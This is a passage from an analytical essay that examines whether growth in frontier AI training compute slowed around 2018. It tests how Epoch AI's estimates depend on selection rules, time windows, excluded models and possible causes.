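| Record-setters | Higher than that of every earlier model | Leaves very few models |
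| Tenth of the record | At least 10% of the previous record | One giant model raises the threshold for all later ones |
| Running top N | Among the N largest up to its release | Early models qualify easily |

The 3.7x figure comes from the Z-score rule, which sets its threshold relative to the average model. If the spread of models stays the same, the threshold rises exactly as fast as the average, so it is unsurprising that 3.7x is closer to the 4.1x for all notable models than to the 5.3x for the top ten. The top-ten threshold is the compute of the tenth-largest model so far, which does not depend on the average.

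Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, compared four ways of selecting models, measuring growth in training cost instead of compute. Three gave similar growth rates. The fourth, which is close to the Z-score rule, selected models by their distance above the compute trend. It left out many earlier models and gave slower growth because it imposed what they call an "artificially flat floor".

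The Z-score rule's floor is flat only relative to the top ten's, which could equally be called artificially steep because it rises faster whenever developers release more models. The top ten is better for measuring how fast the world's largest training runs are growing. The Z-score rule comes closer to measuring how fast a developer has to scale up to stay equally far ahead of the field.

A better argument for the top ten is that it doesn't depend on how thoroughly researchers collect small models. Sevilla and colleagues noted that recent obscure papers are easier to find than old ones. Adding the recent ones would usually lower the recent average, and with it the threshold for the Z-score rule, even if the frontier hadn't changed. The top ten requires only that the database contain the largest models, which it covers better. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) makes this point about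 Epoch AI's list of notable models. For example, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10²³ FLOP, by then far below the frontier, only 156 were notable.

The two rules based on the record leave much smaller samples. In a typical year since 2010, Epoch AI counted only three notable models with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Lohn, who found strong evidence of a slowdown, used a similar cutoff. Record-setters are rarer still, though their compute doesn't always grow at a very different rate from that of a larger group. In its comparison of Chinese and other models, Epoch AI found that since late 2021 the record outside China grew 4.2x a year, compared with 4.8x for the top ten.

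Epoch AI didn't report whether a break also fits the 2024 data better than a straight line under the Z-score rule. The 3.7x figure therefore shows that the definition affects the overall growth rate, but not whether it affects the slowdown.

### Two robustness checks

Both definitions have passed a robustness check. Growth in the large-scale group that Sevilla and colleagues studied stayed between 2.0x and 2.2x a year whether the Z-score threshold was 0.76, 0.6 or 0.54.

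Epoch AI varied the length of its list from 5 to 20 models.

| Length of list | Growth a year, straight line | BIC lead of a break |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.32x | 38 |
| 10 | 5.27x | 40 |
| 15 | 5.32x | 48 |
| 20 | 5.43x | 49 |

Growth stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year across all sixteen lengths, and a trend with a break scored better than a straight line in every resample. Choosing ten rather than another number therefore hardly matters. Epoch AI's later decision to define the frontier as the top five shouldn't change the straight-line growth rate much either.

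But this check doesn't test the selection rule itself. Every model in a running top five is also in the top ten and the top twenty, so the samples share their most important models. They also share any bias that comes from ranking models against all earlier ones. Changing the length of the list moves the growth rate by at most 0.02 orders of magnitude a year, while switching from the top ten to the Z-score rule moves it by 0.16.

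The check also seems to include the AlphaGo systems. For a list of ten, the interval for the break's BIC lead is 23 to 57 points, almost the same as the kink's 23 to 56 with those systems in the sample. Without them, the kink led by only 21 points. Epoch AI labels the break in this check a jump, but the numbers fit the kink better. Either way, the check provides little evidence on whether Epoch AI's preferred trend, which excludes the AlphaGo systems, would hold with a longer or shorter list. It also doesn't give the date of the break or the growth rates on either side.

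Epoch AI did a similar check on more recent growth in an analysis of why training compute had risen. Training compute grew 4.2x a year among the 63 models that entered the top ten from 2018 onwards, and using the top 5 or top 15 instead didn't change the rate significantly. This supports the growth rate after the break, but because the sample starts in 2018, it can't show whether growth was faster before then.

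### How a ranking can bend a straight trend

A top-ten list can show a slowdown even if training compute grows at a constant rate in every part of the field, because the number of models increases and the first models on the list are ranked against few others.

The number of notable models with compute estimates has grown about 18% a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, and reached 44 in 2023. That rate implies about five in 2010. The largest of fifty models will usually be further above the average than the largest of five. If compute follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the largest of five models is on average 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of fifty is 2.2.

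The training compute of notable models has a standard deviation of about 1.8 orders of magnitude (OOMs). If the number of models rose from five a year to fifty over fourteen years, the compute of the largest model would therefore grow about 0.14 OOMs a year faster. If the average model's compute grew 4x a year, the largest model's would grow about 5.5x, even though no developer had scaled up faster than the rest.

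This extra growth fades only slowly while the number of models keeps rising. If the number stops rising, the extra growth stops too, and the frontier trend bends even though the average trend stays straight. The number of notable models with compute estimates has fallen slightly since 2021, perhaps because the database lags behind new releases. This decline might bend the frontier trend after 2021, but it can't explain a break in 2018.

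The start of the list matters more, because a running top ten that begins empty includes the first ten models automatically, however small they are. After that, a model enters only if it is larger than the tenth-largest so far. Early entries are therefore close to the field's average and later ones are far above it, so the list appears to show fast growth.

The table below uses invented data for illustration. Average compute grows exactly 4x a year, and individual models' compute is spread around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.8 orders of magnitude. Developers release five models a year at first, and that number grows 18% a year. The list starts empty in January 2010.

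| Date | Models released a year | Share of new models that enter the top ten | Average height of new entries above the whole field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to autumn 2011 | 5 to 7 | 100% | 0 OOMs |
| January 2014 | 10 | 57% | 1.2 OOMs |
| January 2018 | 19 | 34% | 1.9 OOMs |
| January 2021 | 31 | 23% | 2.4 OOMs |
| January 2024 | 51 | 16% | 2.8 OOMs |

Fitting separate lines to the entries before and after 2018 would give growth of between 7x and 8x a year, followed by 5.5x. This false slowdown is about 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, close to the 0.18 estimated from Epoch AI's results without the AlphaGo systems.

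The size of the false slowdown depends heavily on how widely models' training compute is scattered. With a standard deviation of 1 OOM instead of 1.8, growth appears to slow only from 5.3x to 4.8x a year, or by 0.04 OOMs a year. The wider scatter produces about 90 frontier models by May 2024, about as many as in Epoch AI's sample, but their compute grows too fast, at 6.3x a year over the whole period. The narrower scatter gives a more realistic 5.0x a year but too many frontier models, about 125. Selection could therefore account for anything from a fifth to four-fifths of the measured slowdown.

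There are two reasons to think the true share is towards the lower end. First, the bend in the imaginary field is sharpest in the first few years, so a search for a single break would tend to find one well before 2018. But Epoch AI's interval for the kink without the AlphaGo systems starts only in October 2016. Second, the list may not have started empty. Epoch AI doesn't say in its article whether it ranked models against those released before 2010. If it did, some older models would already have been on the list, making it harder for small new models to get on.

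Selection could also explain why frontier models seem to scatter less around the trend after 2018. An open list includes small models as well as large ones, while a competitive list includes only the largest, which are closer together. In the illustration with wide scatter, the spread of new entries falls from 1.8 OOMs at the start to 0.8 in 2024. In the real data, much of the BIC advantage of a trend with a break probably comes from similar narrowing, so that advantage may partly result from the ranking.

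Real lists of early models do include some that used far less compute than others from the same period. A table of large-scale models by Epoch AI includes PolyNet, a vision model from November 2016 that cost about $600 to train. It used 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a hundredth of the compute used for Google's neural translation system, which was released less than two months earlier.

An analyst could remove most of the start-up effect by ranking models from 2010 onwards but fitting the trend only from about 2013, when the list had become more competitive. Letting the list grow with the number of models, for instance by taking the top tenth of each year's releases, would also help. But a top tenth depends on how many small models the database contains, which is the problem the top ten was meant to avoid.

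### Language models

The choice of field changes the result even more than the definition of the frontier does. Epoch AI found that training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year (interval 7.4x to 12.2x) from June 2017, when the transformer appeared, to May 2024. That is well above the 4.1x a year for all notable models since 2010. A straight line fits the language models best, and adding a kink makes the BIC 10 points worse.

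The ten largest language models follow a different pattern. Adding a kink in June 2020, close to the release of GPT-3, improves the BIC by 15 points, gives the better fit in 98% of resamples, and lowers the cross-validation error from 0.51 to 0.42. Growth after the kink was 5.0x a year (interval 3.1x to 7.3x). A fit that allows a jump is about equally good and gives 6.7x a year.

Epoch AI's explanation is that language models started small, grew quickly as the field became popular, and grew more slowly once they caught up with the largest AI models of any kind. This is plausible because a developer whose model uses a thousandth of the compute of the largest one can increase compute very quickly with hardware that others already use. Once its model is the largest, further growth requires a larger cluster than anyone has used for training.

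Measuring from the first transformer makes this catching-up look faster than it was. That model used about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³ three years later, which is growth of nearly 40x a year. But Google's translation system of September 2016, which Epoch AI classifies as a language model, had already used 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. From that system to GPT-3, compute grew only 2.8x a year.

Neither pair of models gives a fair estimate of the trend, because the transformer was small for its time and the translation system was exceptionally large. But the pairs show how much the result depends on starting the sample in June 2017, nine months after the translation system appeared. Epoch AI chose that date because it had compute estimates for only 21 notable language models from before then. If the ranking also started then, the first ten models entered the list automatically, so part of the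 slowdown could come from how the models were selected.

In its later comparison of Chinese and other models, Epoch AI reversed the order of selection. It first took the ten largest models of any kind in each group, then kept the language models and multimodal models (which also handle images or other data) released since 2018. This mainly left out language models from before 2020 that were still catching up. For the 60 models from outside China, Epoch AI chose a straight line with no break, showing growth of 4.8x a year.

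A kink in December 2019, followed by 4.3x growth, had the lowest BIC, but the line was close enough that Epoch AI chose it under its rule for near-ties. When Epoch AI lowered the minimum number of models on each side of a break from ten to five, it chose a break in late 2019, followed by 4.4x growth. For the 49 Chinese models, it chose a kink in October 2021, followed by growth of 2.9x a year.

The choice of models affects the estimate of recent growth much less than it affects the evidence for a break. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute for frontier language models has grown roughly 5x a year since 2020, with an interval of 4x to 6x. The estimated rate before 2020 depends mainly on whether the sample includes small language models that were not yet near the frontier.

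The language-model slowdown also doesn't match the 2018 slowdown well. The interval for its date runs from April 2019 to December 2021, which overlaps by only a few months with the interval for the frontier as a whole, October 2016 to August 2019. It is best treated as a separate event, not as confirmation of the earlier one.

### Leading companies

Analysing one company at a time removes some of these changes in the sample, because the same organisation or its predecessors developed all the models. Epoch AI did this for three companies, using models that were among their company's ten largest when released.

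| Company | Period | Growth a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2017 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 2.5x to 10.2x |
| Google DeepMind | July 2012 to May 2024 | 4.9x | 3.8x to 6.1x |
| Meta AI | July 2015 to May 2024 | 7.1x | 4.8x to 10.1x |

These rates are consistent with the 5.3x for the whole frontier, but the intervals are wide enough to fit rather different trends too. If the sample contains only OpenAI's five main GPT models, estimated growth rises to 10.9x a year, with an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x. Epoch AI rightly puts little weight on a trend from five models, and notes that this growth slowed over time.

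OpenAI's sample begins only months before 2018, so it can't show a change in that year. Meta's sample covers two and a half years before 2018, but of the three companies, Epoch AI reported a test for a break in the trend only for Google DeepMind. It ran that test to find out whether Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model at the time, marked a speed-up.

As noted in the analysis of the AlphaGo systems, adding a kink or a jump in January 2018 greatly improved BIC for Google DeepMind but made cross-validation worse. Growth after the break is 3.5x a year with a kink and 5.2x with a jump, compared with 4.9x for a straight line. The interval for the date of the kink runs from July 2017 to May 2021.

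Google DeepMind's break adds little separate evidence for a slowdown in 2018. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were DeepMind programs, and Epoch AI doesn't mention excluding them from the company's list. These two models steepen the early frontier trend, and they would have even more influence on a list with fewer models. The company's models are also far more scattered, typically 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 15) from the straight line, which Epoch AI was right to keep.

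### When a new field reaches the top

The results for separate fields show that compute growth at the frontier can change even when growth in each field stays constant. Suppose training compute for the largest vision model starts at 10¹⁹ FLOP and grows 4x a year, while compute for the largest language model starts at 10¹⁶ FLOP and grows 20x a year. Language models gain on vision models by a factor of five each year and overtake them after a little over four years. Growth at the frontier then rises from 4x to 20x a year.

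If language models instead slow to 4x a year when they catch up with the frontier, the language trend has a sharp break but the frontier trend has none. This is close to Epoch AI's account of what happened around 2020.

Growth in frontier training compute can slow in a similar way when the field with the largest models stops scaling up, because the record doesn't rise until another field overtakes it. This roughly describes 2017 to 2020, when DeepMind's Go programs held the record and language models were still catching up. Excluding those programs removes the most obvious case, but other changes in the mix of fields remain.

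Sevilla and colleagues estimated growth in separate fields from 2009 to 2022.

| Field | Models | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 months | 4.0x |
| Language | 36 | 4.8 months | 5.7x |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 months | 6.3x |
| Other | 19 | 6.8 months | 3.4x |

The growth rate for games is too uncertain to be of much use, since its interval includes zero growth. The other rates suggest that a shift from vision to language models would have sped up growth at the frontier, so this shift alone can't explain a slowdown.

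But before 2018 the frontier grew an estimated 6.3x a year even without the AlphaGo systems, faster than either vision or language models in this table. The comparison is rough, because the table covers a longer period and includes small models as well as large ones. Still, part of the early growth may have come from new kinds of project reaching the frontier, such as Google's translation system in 2016. Each field can add growth this way only once, so this source of growth would have shrunk when language models came to make up most of the largest training runs, even if developers within each field had kept scaling up at the same rate.

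## How does the choice of time window change the result?

Moving the end of the window from June 2020 to May 2024 lowered Epoch AI's estimated growth rate for frontier models and raised it for notable models. Both windows start in 2010, and the brackets show 90% intervals.

| Models | Growth a year to June 2020 | Growth a year to May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | 6.9x (5.9x–8.0x) | 5.3x (4.9x–5.7x) |
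| Notable | 3.2x (2.7x–3.8x) | 4.1x (3.7x–4.6x) |

An analyst in mid-2020 would have concluded that frontier training compute was more than doubling every year relative to the rest of the field. By 2024, the two growth rates were only about 30% apart.

Neither change is likely to be due to chance. The longer sample contains every model in the shorter one, so their estimates should differ less by chance than the intervals suggest. If the models are independent, each change is about three standard errors from zero. Epoch AI also chose the June 2020 cutoff to see the trend before GPT-3, and didn't search for the date that made the difference largest.

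For notable models, this is somewhat better evidence of a change than the search for a kink provided. But it doesn't show that growth sped up, because a one-off rise in the level of compute, or a change in the kind of model that counts as notable, would also have raised the estimated growth rate.

The rate of 6.9x a year for frontier models probably overstates how fast developers scaled up. The AlphaGo systems come three-quarters of the way through the shorter window, where high points make the fitted line steeper. If Epoch AI left them in, and they were 100 times above the trend, they raised the rate from about 6.6x to 6.9x. The first ten models also enter the top-ten list automatically, which affects the measured rate more in a short window. In the previous section's imaginary field, where the growth rate never changes, the measured rate would be roughly 7x a year for the window ending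 in June 2020 and 6.3x for the one ending in May 2024.

### OpenAI's years with twice as many models

Sevilla and colleagues repeated OpenAI's calculation for the same years with 31 models instead of 15 and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4. The doubling time for 2012 to 2022 was longer, at 5.7 months, so the years OpenAI covered contributed more to its fast growth rate than its small sample did.

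The table shows growth a year for each window, with the doubling time in brackets. It starts with AlexNet and splits the sample at AlphaZero. (The text of the paper dates AlphaZero to December 2018, but its table has the correct date, December 2017.)

| Window | All models | Without large-scale models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 9.5x (3.7 months) | 6.3x (4.5 months) |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 6.3x (4.5 months) | 7.2x (4.2 months) |
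| September 2012 to February 2022 | 4.3x (5.7 months) | 4.3x (5.7 months) |

Sevilla and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the gap between 3.7 and 5.7 months: either a single trend slowed after 2017, or OpenAI had mixed two trends together. Their evidence for the second is in the right-hand column, where growth without the large-scale models was about as fast after 2017 as before.

Neither reading is enough by itself, because training compute grew more slowly over the whole period (4.3x a year) than in either part (9.5x, then 6.3x). If the trend slows without a jump, a line fitted to all the data must have a slope between those of the two parts. The whole-period rate is still lower than both when the large-scale models are removed.

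Both parts look steep because the data is split where the level of training compute drops. For all models, the first fitted line ends at 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts at 5 × 10¹⁹, which is 20 times lower. Without the large-scale models, the drop is about fivefold. The first window ends just after a run of very large game-playing systems, and the second begins in 2018, when many notable models were small. OpenAI had no choice about its end date, but its window happened to end at a peak.

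The start date can matter as much. Sevilla and colleagues also split their data at the beginning of 2016. Compute grew 3.5x a year from then until February 2022, but 6.3x a year from December 2017 to the same end date. The samples differ by only 17 models, but those include some of the largest of their time, and large models near the start of a window flatten the trend line. Starting in 2012 instead of 2010 barely changed the growth rate, because the seven models this removed were close to the trend.

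### How little a short window can tell

For notable models released since February 2022, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 4.4x a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 11.8x. That range includes both much slower growth and growth as fast as OpenAI's earlier trend.

An interval this wide is what one should expect from 27 months of data. If models appear at an even pace, the standard error of the slope is

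3.46 × s ÷ (L × √n)

where s is the typical distance of a model from the line in OOMs, L is the length of the window in years and n is the number of models. With a scatter of 1.8 OOMs, 2.25 years and 100 models, this gives 0.28 OOMs a year, and a 90% interval from about 1.5x to 12x.

A shorter window makes the growth estimate less precise, both because it covers less time and because it contains fewer models. Halving the window makes the standard error 2.8 times as large. At the recent pace of about 44 notable models a year, estimating growth to within 25%, roughly the difference between 4x and 5x a year, would take more than six years of data. There is therefore very little evidence for claims that growth in the training compute of notable models has sped up or slowed down over the last year or two.

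### Why a break in the middle is easiest to find

To detect a kink, an analyst needs a good estimate of growth on both sides of it. A kink near the end of the data leaves few models after it, and the trend has had little time to move away from its old path. The standard error of the change in slope is approximately

1.73 × s ÷ (√n × L × [p × (1 − p)]^1.5)

where p is the share of the window before the kink. The error is smallest when p is one-half and grows quickly towards either end.

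January 2018 is 56% of the way through Epoch AI's window, which is almost the best possible position for detecting a change in growth. Without the AlphaGo systems, estimated growth slowed at that point from about 6.3x to 4.2x a year. The table shows how large a later slowdown would have to be to be as easy to distinguish from noise.

| Date of kink | Share of window before it | Slowdown needed, from 6.3x a year |
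|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | 56% | To 4.2x |
| Early 2020 | 70% | To 3.8x |
| July 2021 | 80% | To 2.9x |
| December 2022 | 90% | To 1.0x (no growth at all) |

Epoch AI found a single break, in 2018, but that is no evidence that growth was steady afterwards. The data end in May 2024, so a change in late 2022 would have been as visible as the 2018 break only if growth had stopped altogether.

Fitting the trend from 2013 would avoid most of the distortion from the early top-ten list. By the same calculation, however, it would raise the standard error of a 2018 kink by about 40%. Starting in 2016 would make the standard error roughly three and a half times as large, which is too large to detect a slowdown of the estimated size.

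### How a gradual slowdown becomes a break

Suppose that growth at the frontier slowed steadily from 7.7x a year in January 2010 to 3.4x in May 2024. Compute would then follow a gentle curve on a logarithmic scale. The best-fitting line with a single kink would bend in March 2017, exactly in the middle of the window, with growth of 6.3x a year before the kink and 4.2x after.

Epoch AI's fit without the AlphaGo systems gives those growth rates, and its interval for the date includes March 2017. The kinked line would also capture 94% of the improvement that the true curve offers over a straight line. With only about 90 scattered models, nobody could distinguish the kinked line from the curve.

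Epoch AI didn't test for a gradual slowdown. The only smooth alternative it tried was a hyperbolic trend, in which growth can speed up but not slow down. Its other models were straight lines and lines with a single break, so it could only model a slowdown as a break.

The dates Epoch AI found give some reason to take this possibility seriously. For frontier models, language models and Google DeepMind's models, the best kink is within ten months of the middle of the window, even though the windows start in 2010, 2017 and 2012 respectively. Epoch AI's later analysis of language models from outside China is an exception, with a kink in December 2019, well before the middle of its window. Still, the choice of window may partly explain the dates in the other three cases.

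A simple test would be to start the sample in 2014. If growth changed abruptly in 2018, the best-fitting kink should stay near 2018. If growth slowed gradually, the kink should move to about 2019. Epoch AI hasn't published this comparison.

If the window extends back to the 1950s, the main change in growth is the speed-up around 2010. In 2024, Epoch AI suggested that growth might have been speeding up smoothly over this longer period. A slowdown in 2018 would then be a slowdown only relative to growth in the 2010s.

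### Growth rates from 2025 and 2026

Training compute grew 4.7x a year in Epoch AI's newer list of notable models, which runs to September 2025, with an interval of 4.3x to 5.2x. This is higher than the 4.1x from May 2024, but the intervals overlap. Besides extending the end date, Epoch AI has revised its definition of a notable model and some of its compute estimates.

The revisions to the AlphaGo systems matter a great deal to whether growth changed around 2018. The list now gives AlphaGo Zero as 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the 3.41 × 10²³ in Epoch AI's *Compute-intensive models*, and AlphaGo Master is down to 3.4 × 10²⁰. Both are far below Google's 2016 translation system, at 6.6 × 10²¹, so neither is an outlier any more. Epoch AI gives no reason alongside the list, but it may have stopped counting the games that the programs played against themselves. If the revised figures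 are right, researchers no longer need to choose whether to include the AlphaGo systems in the trend.

Epoch AI's trends page of November 2026 reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, based on the five largest models at any time, and about 10,000-fold in total. At 5x a year, 10,000-fold growth takes 5.7 years, which is the time from the start of 2020 to the autumn of 2025. Growth at that rate until November 2026 would be about 60,000-fold. The data behind the current figure therefore seem to end about a year before the page's date.

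A window that starts in 2020 can't show whether growth changed in 2018, because it has no earlier data to compare with. It also leaves out the years when language models were catching up with the frontier. The growth rate it gives agrees fairly well with the 4x to 5x that Epoch AI had found for the period after the break.

No new test for a break in 2018 appears in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* or *Data Insights*, whose latest entries run from September to early December 2026. Epoch AI still looks for breaks in other data, and in October 2026 it fitted them to OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents.

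### A rough check with newer data

The list of notable models is detailed enough for a simple check on the frontier. For each date, the table shows the tenth-highest training compute among models released by then, which a new model had to exceed to enter the top ten.

| Date | Tenth-largest model so far (FLOP) | Growth a year since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | – |
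| January 2014 | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 19x |
| January 2016 | 7.0 × 10¹⁸ | 7.3x |
| January 2018 | 3.4 × 10²⁰ | 7.0x |
| January 2020 | 9.0 × 10²¹ | 5.1x |
| January 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.5x |
| January 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.0x |
| September 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.2x |

The 19x in the second row is almost entirely an artefact. The list held exactly ten models in January 2012, so the tenth-largest was also the smallest. A trend that starts in 2010 includes this period.

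Growth still slows when the early years are left out, from 7.2x a year between 2014 and 2018 to 4.4x between 2018 and September 2025. The slowdown is 0.21 OOMs a year, slightly more than the 0.18 estimated from Epoch AI's kink without the AlphaGo systems. Revising the estimates for those systems makes almost no difference here, lowering the threshold for January 2018 from 3.8 × 10²⁰ to 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

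The ranking explains little of this slowdown. In the imaginary field with constant growth, the compute of new top-ten models grows about 6.0x a year from 2014 to 2018 and 5.7x a year from 2018 to 2024. The ranking's effect on Epoch AI's measured slowdown is therefore probably towards the lower end of the range given in the previous section.

This comparison uses a few dates and has no measure of uncertainty, and the 2014 threshold depends on a handful of small models. It is stronger evidence for a slowdown than for a break in 2018. Growth was slowest between 2020 and 2022, and a decline over several years fits the rates at least as well as a sudden change does.

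### Missing models

All the recent figures depend on developers publishing enough information to estimate training compute. Sevilla and colleagues warned in 2022 that their data favoured academic papers over closed commercial systems, and they listed undisclosed large models among the possible reasons why growth in the large-scale group seemed slow.

The gap has widened since. Epoch AI's list of notable models has 22 entries for 2025, including gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, whose parameters OpenAI published, but not GPT-5. In a September 2026 summary of its findings, Epoch AI still named xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. There is no shortage of models, since the whole database had passed 3,700 by late November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

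If the record had kept growing 5x a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. A developer may have trained such a model without revealing enough for an estimate, in which case the missing models make growth since 2018 look too slow and the slowdown too large. It is also possible that nobody has, and the flat record is accurate. When Lyzhov examined the record in 2021, it had hardly moved for three years, but it soon started to climb again.

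GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, and other leading models also fell below the trend. In a footnote to its article on the two models, Epoch AI says that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. That is growth of at most 1.6x a year, compared with 5x for the largest runs. The best models were no longer the same as the largest ones. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes arguments that growth had only paused, because companies had run short of chips and found cheaper ways to improve their models.

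Leaving out models like GPT-5 can bias the trend upwards. Including a closed model that is large enough for the top ten but well below the record would lower the end of the fitted line. If developers and analysts pay more attention to record-breaking runs than to moderate ones, the available estimates will be too high on average, and the slowdown since 2018 will look smaller than it is.

Missing models could change the estimated growth rate moderately. Suppose 65 frontier models are spread evenly from 2018 to September 2025, their training compute grows 4.2x a year, and eight more models are missing from the last year. If the missing models used three times as much compute as the trend implies, adding them would raise growth to about 4.5x a year. If they used a third as much as the trend implies, adding them would lower it to about 3.9x. Missing every model from 2026 would be less harmful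 in one respect, because it would only end the window earlier, but the result would then not cover growth in 2026.

For notable models, the bias probably makes growth since 2018 look faster than it was. Small academic models need years to collect enough citations to qualify, while a large commercial model can qualify at once through its users or its cost. Epoch AI also aims to add major models within two weeks of release, but adds others only when it reviews the literature. The last few years of the sample therefore contain too few small models, which raises the end of the trend line.

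Spending gives some indirect evidence about the missing period. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that spending on compute was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x at OpenAI. According to its trends page, AI chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. At these rates, the two companies could increase their total compute by roughly 4.5x to 6x a year. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. None of these figures measures the size of a single training run, because companies also use their chips for experiments and serving customers.

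## What could have slowed growth around 2018?

The case for a break in 2018 would be stronger if an event around that time could have caused it. The cause would also have to fit two facts. Excluding the AlphaGo systems, frontier growth fell only from about 6.3x to 4.2x a year, so developers kept scaling up quickly. Training compute for notable models as a whole didn't slow, which counts against any cause that would have affected small and large projects alike.

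### The compute overhang

Epoch AI suggests that 2010 to 2018 was a "compute overhang", when machine-learning experiments used little of the available compute. Once developers realised that deep learning gave good results at larger scale, they could increase training compute quickly by using more of the existing chips in small but expanding clusters. Beyond roughly 10²² FLOP, a training run needed a large dedicated cluster and better hardware, and growth slowed. Epoch AI says it isn't confident in this explanation.

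If this explanation is right, growth should have slowed at a certain scale, which the largest models would have reached first. Google's translation system of September 2016 was close to 10²² FLOP, at 6.6 × 10²¹, but the tenth-largest model to date didn't reach 10²² until about the start of 2020. Growth should have slowed gradually between those dates. That fits Epoch AI's interval for the kink, October 2016 to August 2019, though an interval that wide would fit many explanations. It also fits the top-ten threshold, which rose more and more slowly from 2016 to 2022. But growth then recovered, which a lasting constraint doesn't explain.

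Language models offer a second test because most of them reached this scale later. Several large ones used around 10²² FLOP in 2019, and Epoch AI's best date for their slowdown is June 2020. That timing is consistent with a limit at this scale, but language models may instead have slowed because they had caught up with the frontier. By June 2020, 10²² FLOP was about what a model needed to enter the top ten.

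The figure of 10²² FLOP is doubtful, because the number of chips it requires depends on their speed. Google trained its 2016 translation system on Nvidia's K80. At the speed and utilisation that OpenAI assumed, a month-long run of 10²² FLOP would have taken about 1,400 K80s. With Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, it would have taken about 120, at the 16-bit speed and utilisation that Lyzhov assumed. A run that needed an exceptional cluster in 2016 could therefore fit on a fairly small one soon afterwards, so any limit was more likely on the number of chips than on the number of operations.

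OpenAI's 2018 article also contains evidence that developers had not used up the overhang. According to the article, companies still spent most of their neural-network compute on running finished models, and could move much larger fleets of chips to training if they had enough reason to. Epoch AI's explanation can still be right only if those chips were unsuitable for large training runs, for instance because the connections between them were too slow.

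### The causes proposed in 2022

Sevilla and colleagues listed four possible causes of slow growth among large-scale models between 2016 and 2022, though they weren't trying to explain a break in 2018. Their first candidate, the global chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, came too late to cause one. In 2021, graphics chips sold in Germany and Austria for up to three times the recommended price, and Nvidia reportedly struggled to supply its new A100. The top-ten threshold rose most slowly between the start of 2020 and the start of 2022, so the shortage may have held down growth after the break.

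The second candidate, engineering difficulty, fits the date better. When a model is too large for one chip's memory, engineers have to split it across many chips that exchange results throughout training. Mistakes are also expensive to fix. After training GPT-3, OpenAI discovered that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, but it couldn't afford to retrain the model.

Some of the largest runs before 2018 avoided much of this difficulty because they consisted of nearly independent jobs. Neural Architecture Search trained 12,800 small networks, and AlphaGo Zero's chips mostly played separate games. From about 2019, more of the largest runs trained a single language model. Lohn and Musser report that a single copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, from 2021, took up 280 GPUs. They call the traffic between chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models. This obstacle would affect the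 largest runs but not small projects, which fits the data. However, the change may have come slightly too late to explain a slowdown around 2018, and neither paper measures how much it slowed growth.

The third candidate is a limit on budgets. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate that Google's 2019 T5 project might have cost $10 million in cloud computing. OpenAI has said it spent $100 million on GPT-4, its 2023 model, so budgets had no fixed ceiling. If they had, compute would have grown only as fast as chips became cheaper, far below 4.2x a year. Spending may still have grown more slowly than before. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending, but it gives one rate for the whole period, which doesn't show whether spending growth slowed around 2018.

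Lohn suggested that diminishing returns could make companies more reluctant to spend. He estimated that raising the training budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the success rate on a set of programming problems from about 65% to 75%, and that a billion-dollar model would reach only about 80%. But these returns follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute improves performance by the same proportion at any scale, so they were already diminishing before 2018. Diminishing returns could therefore explain a slowdown only if costs had also become hard to afford.

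Chip prices look like a more promising explanation at first, because the timing fits. Lohn and Musser report that the price of computation hadn't fallen since 2017. For 32-bit arithmetic, the A100 of 2020 gave only 5% more speed per dollar than the V100. Some estimates suggest that compute per dollar had been doubling every three to five years. Losing that improvement would reduce growth by 0.06 to 0.10 OOMs a year, which is between a third and just over half of the estimated frontier slowdown.

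However, AI developers were moving to less precise arithmetic, which Lohn and Musser say let the newest chips train models two to three times faster than in 2017. Even after accounting for the A100's higher rental price, training speed per dollar improved by 1.2x to 1.4x a year, at least as fast as before. Besides, higher prices should have slowed small projects as well as large ones.

The last candidate on the 2022 list is that companies trained larger models without disclosing them. For this to explain the whole slowdown, the true frontier of training compute would have had to keep growing 6.3x a year and reach about 13 times the known frontier by May 2024. Gemini Ultra, the largest known model at that time, used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Thirteen times that is more than the compute used for Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025. Undisclosed models could have hidden some growth, but they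 are very unlikely to have hidden that much.

### Chips, time and speed since 2018

For the 63 frontier models released from 2018 onwards, Epoch AI divided the growth of training compute into three factors: the number of chips in a run, the length of the run and the speed of each chip. It left out fine-tuned versions of existing models.

| Factor | Growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile | Approximate share of growth |
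|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x | 40% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x | 27% |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17x | 3.74x–4.62x | – |

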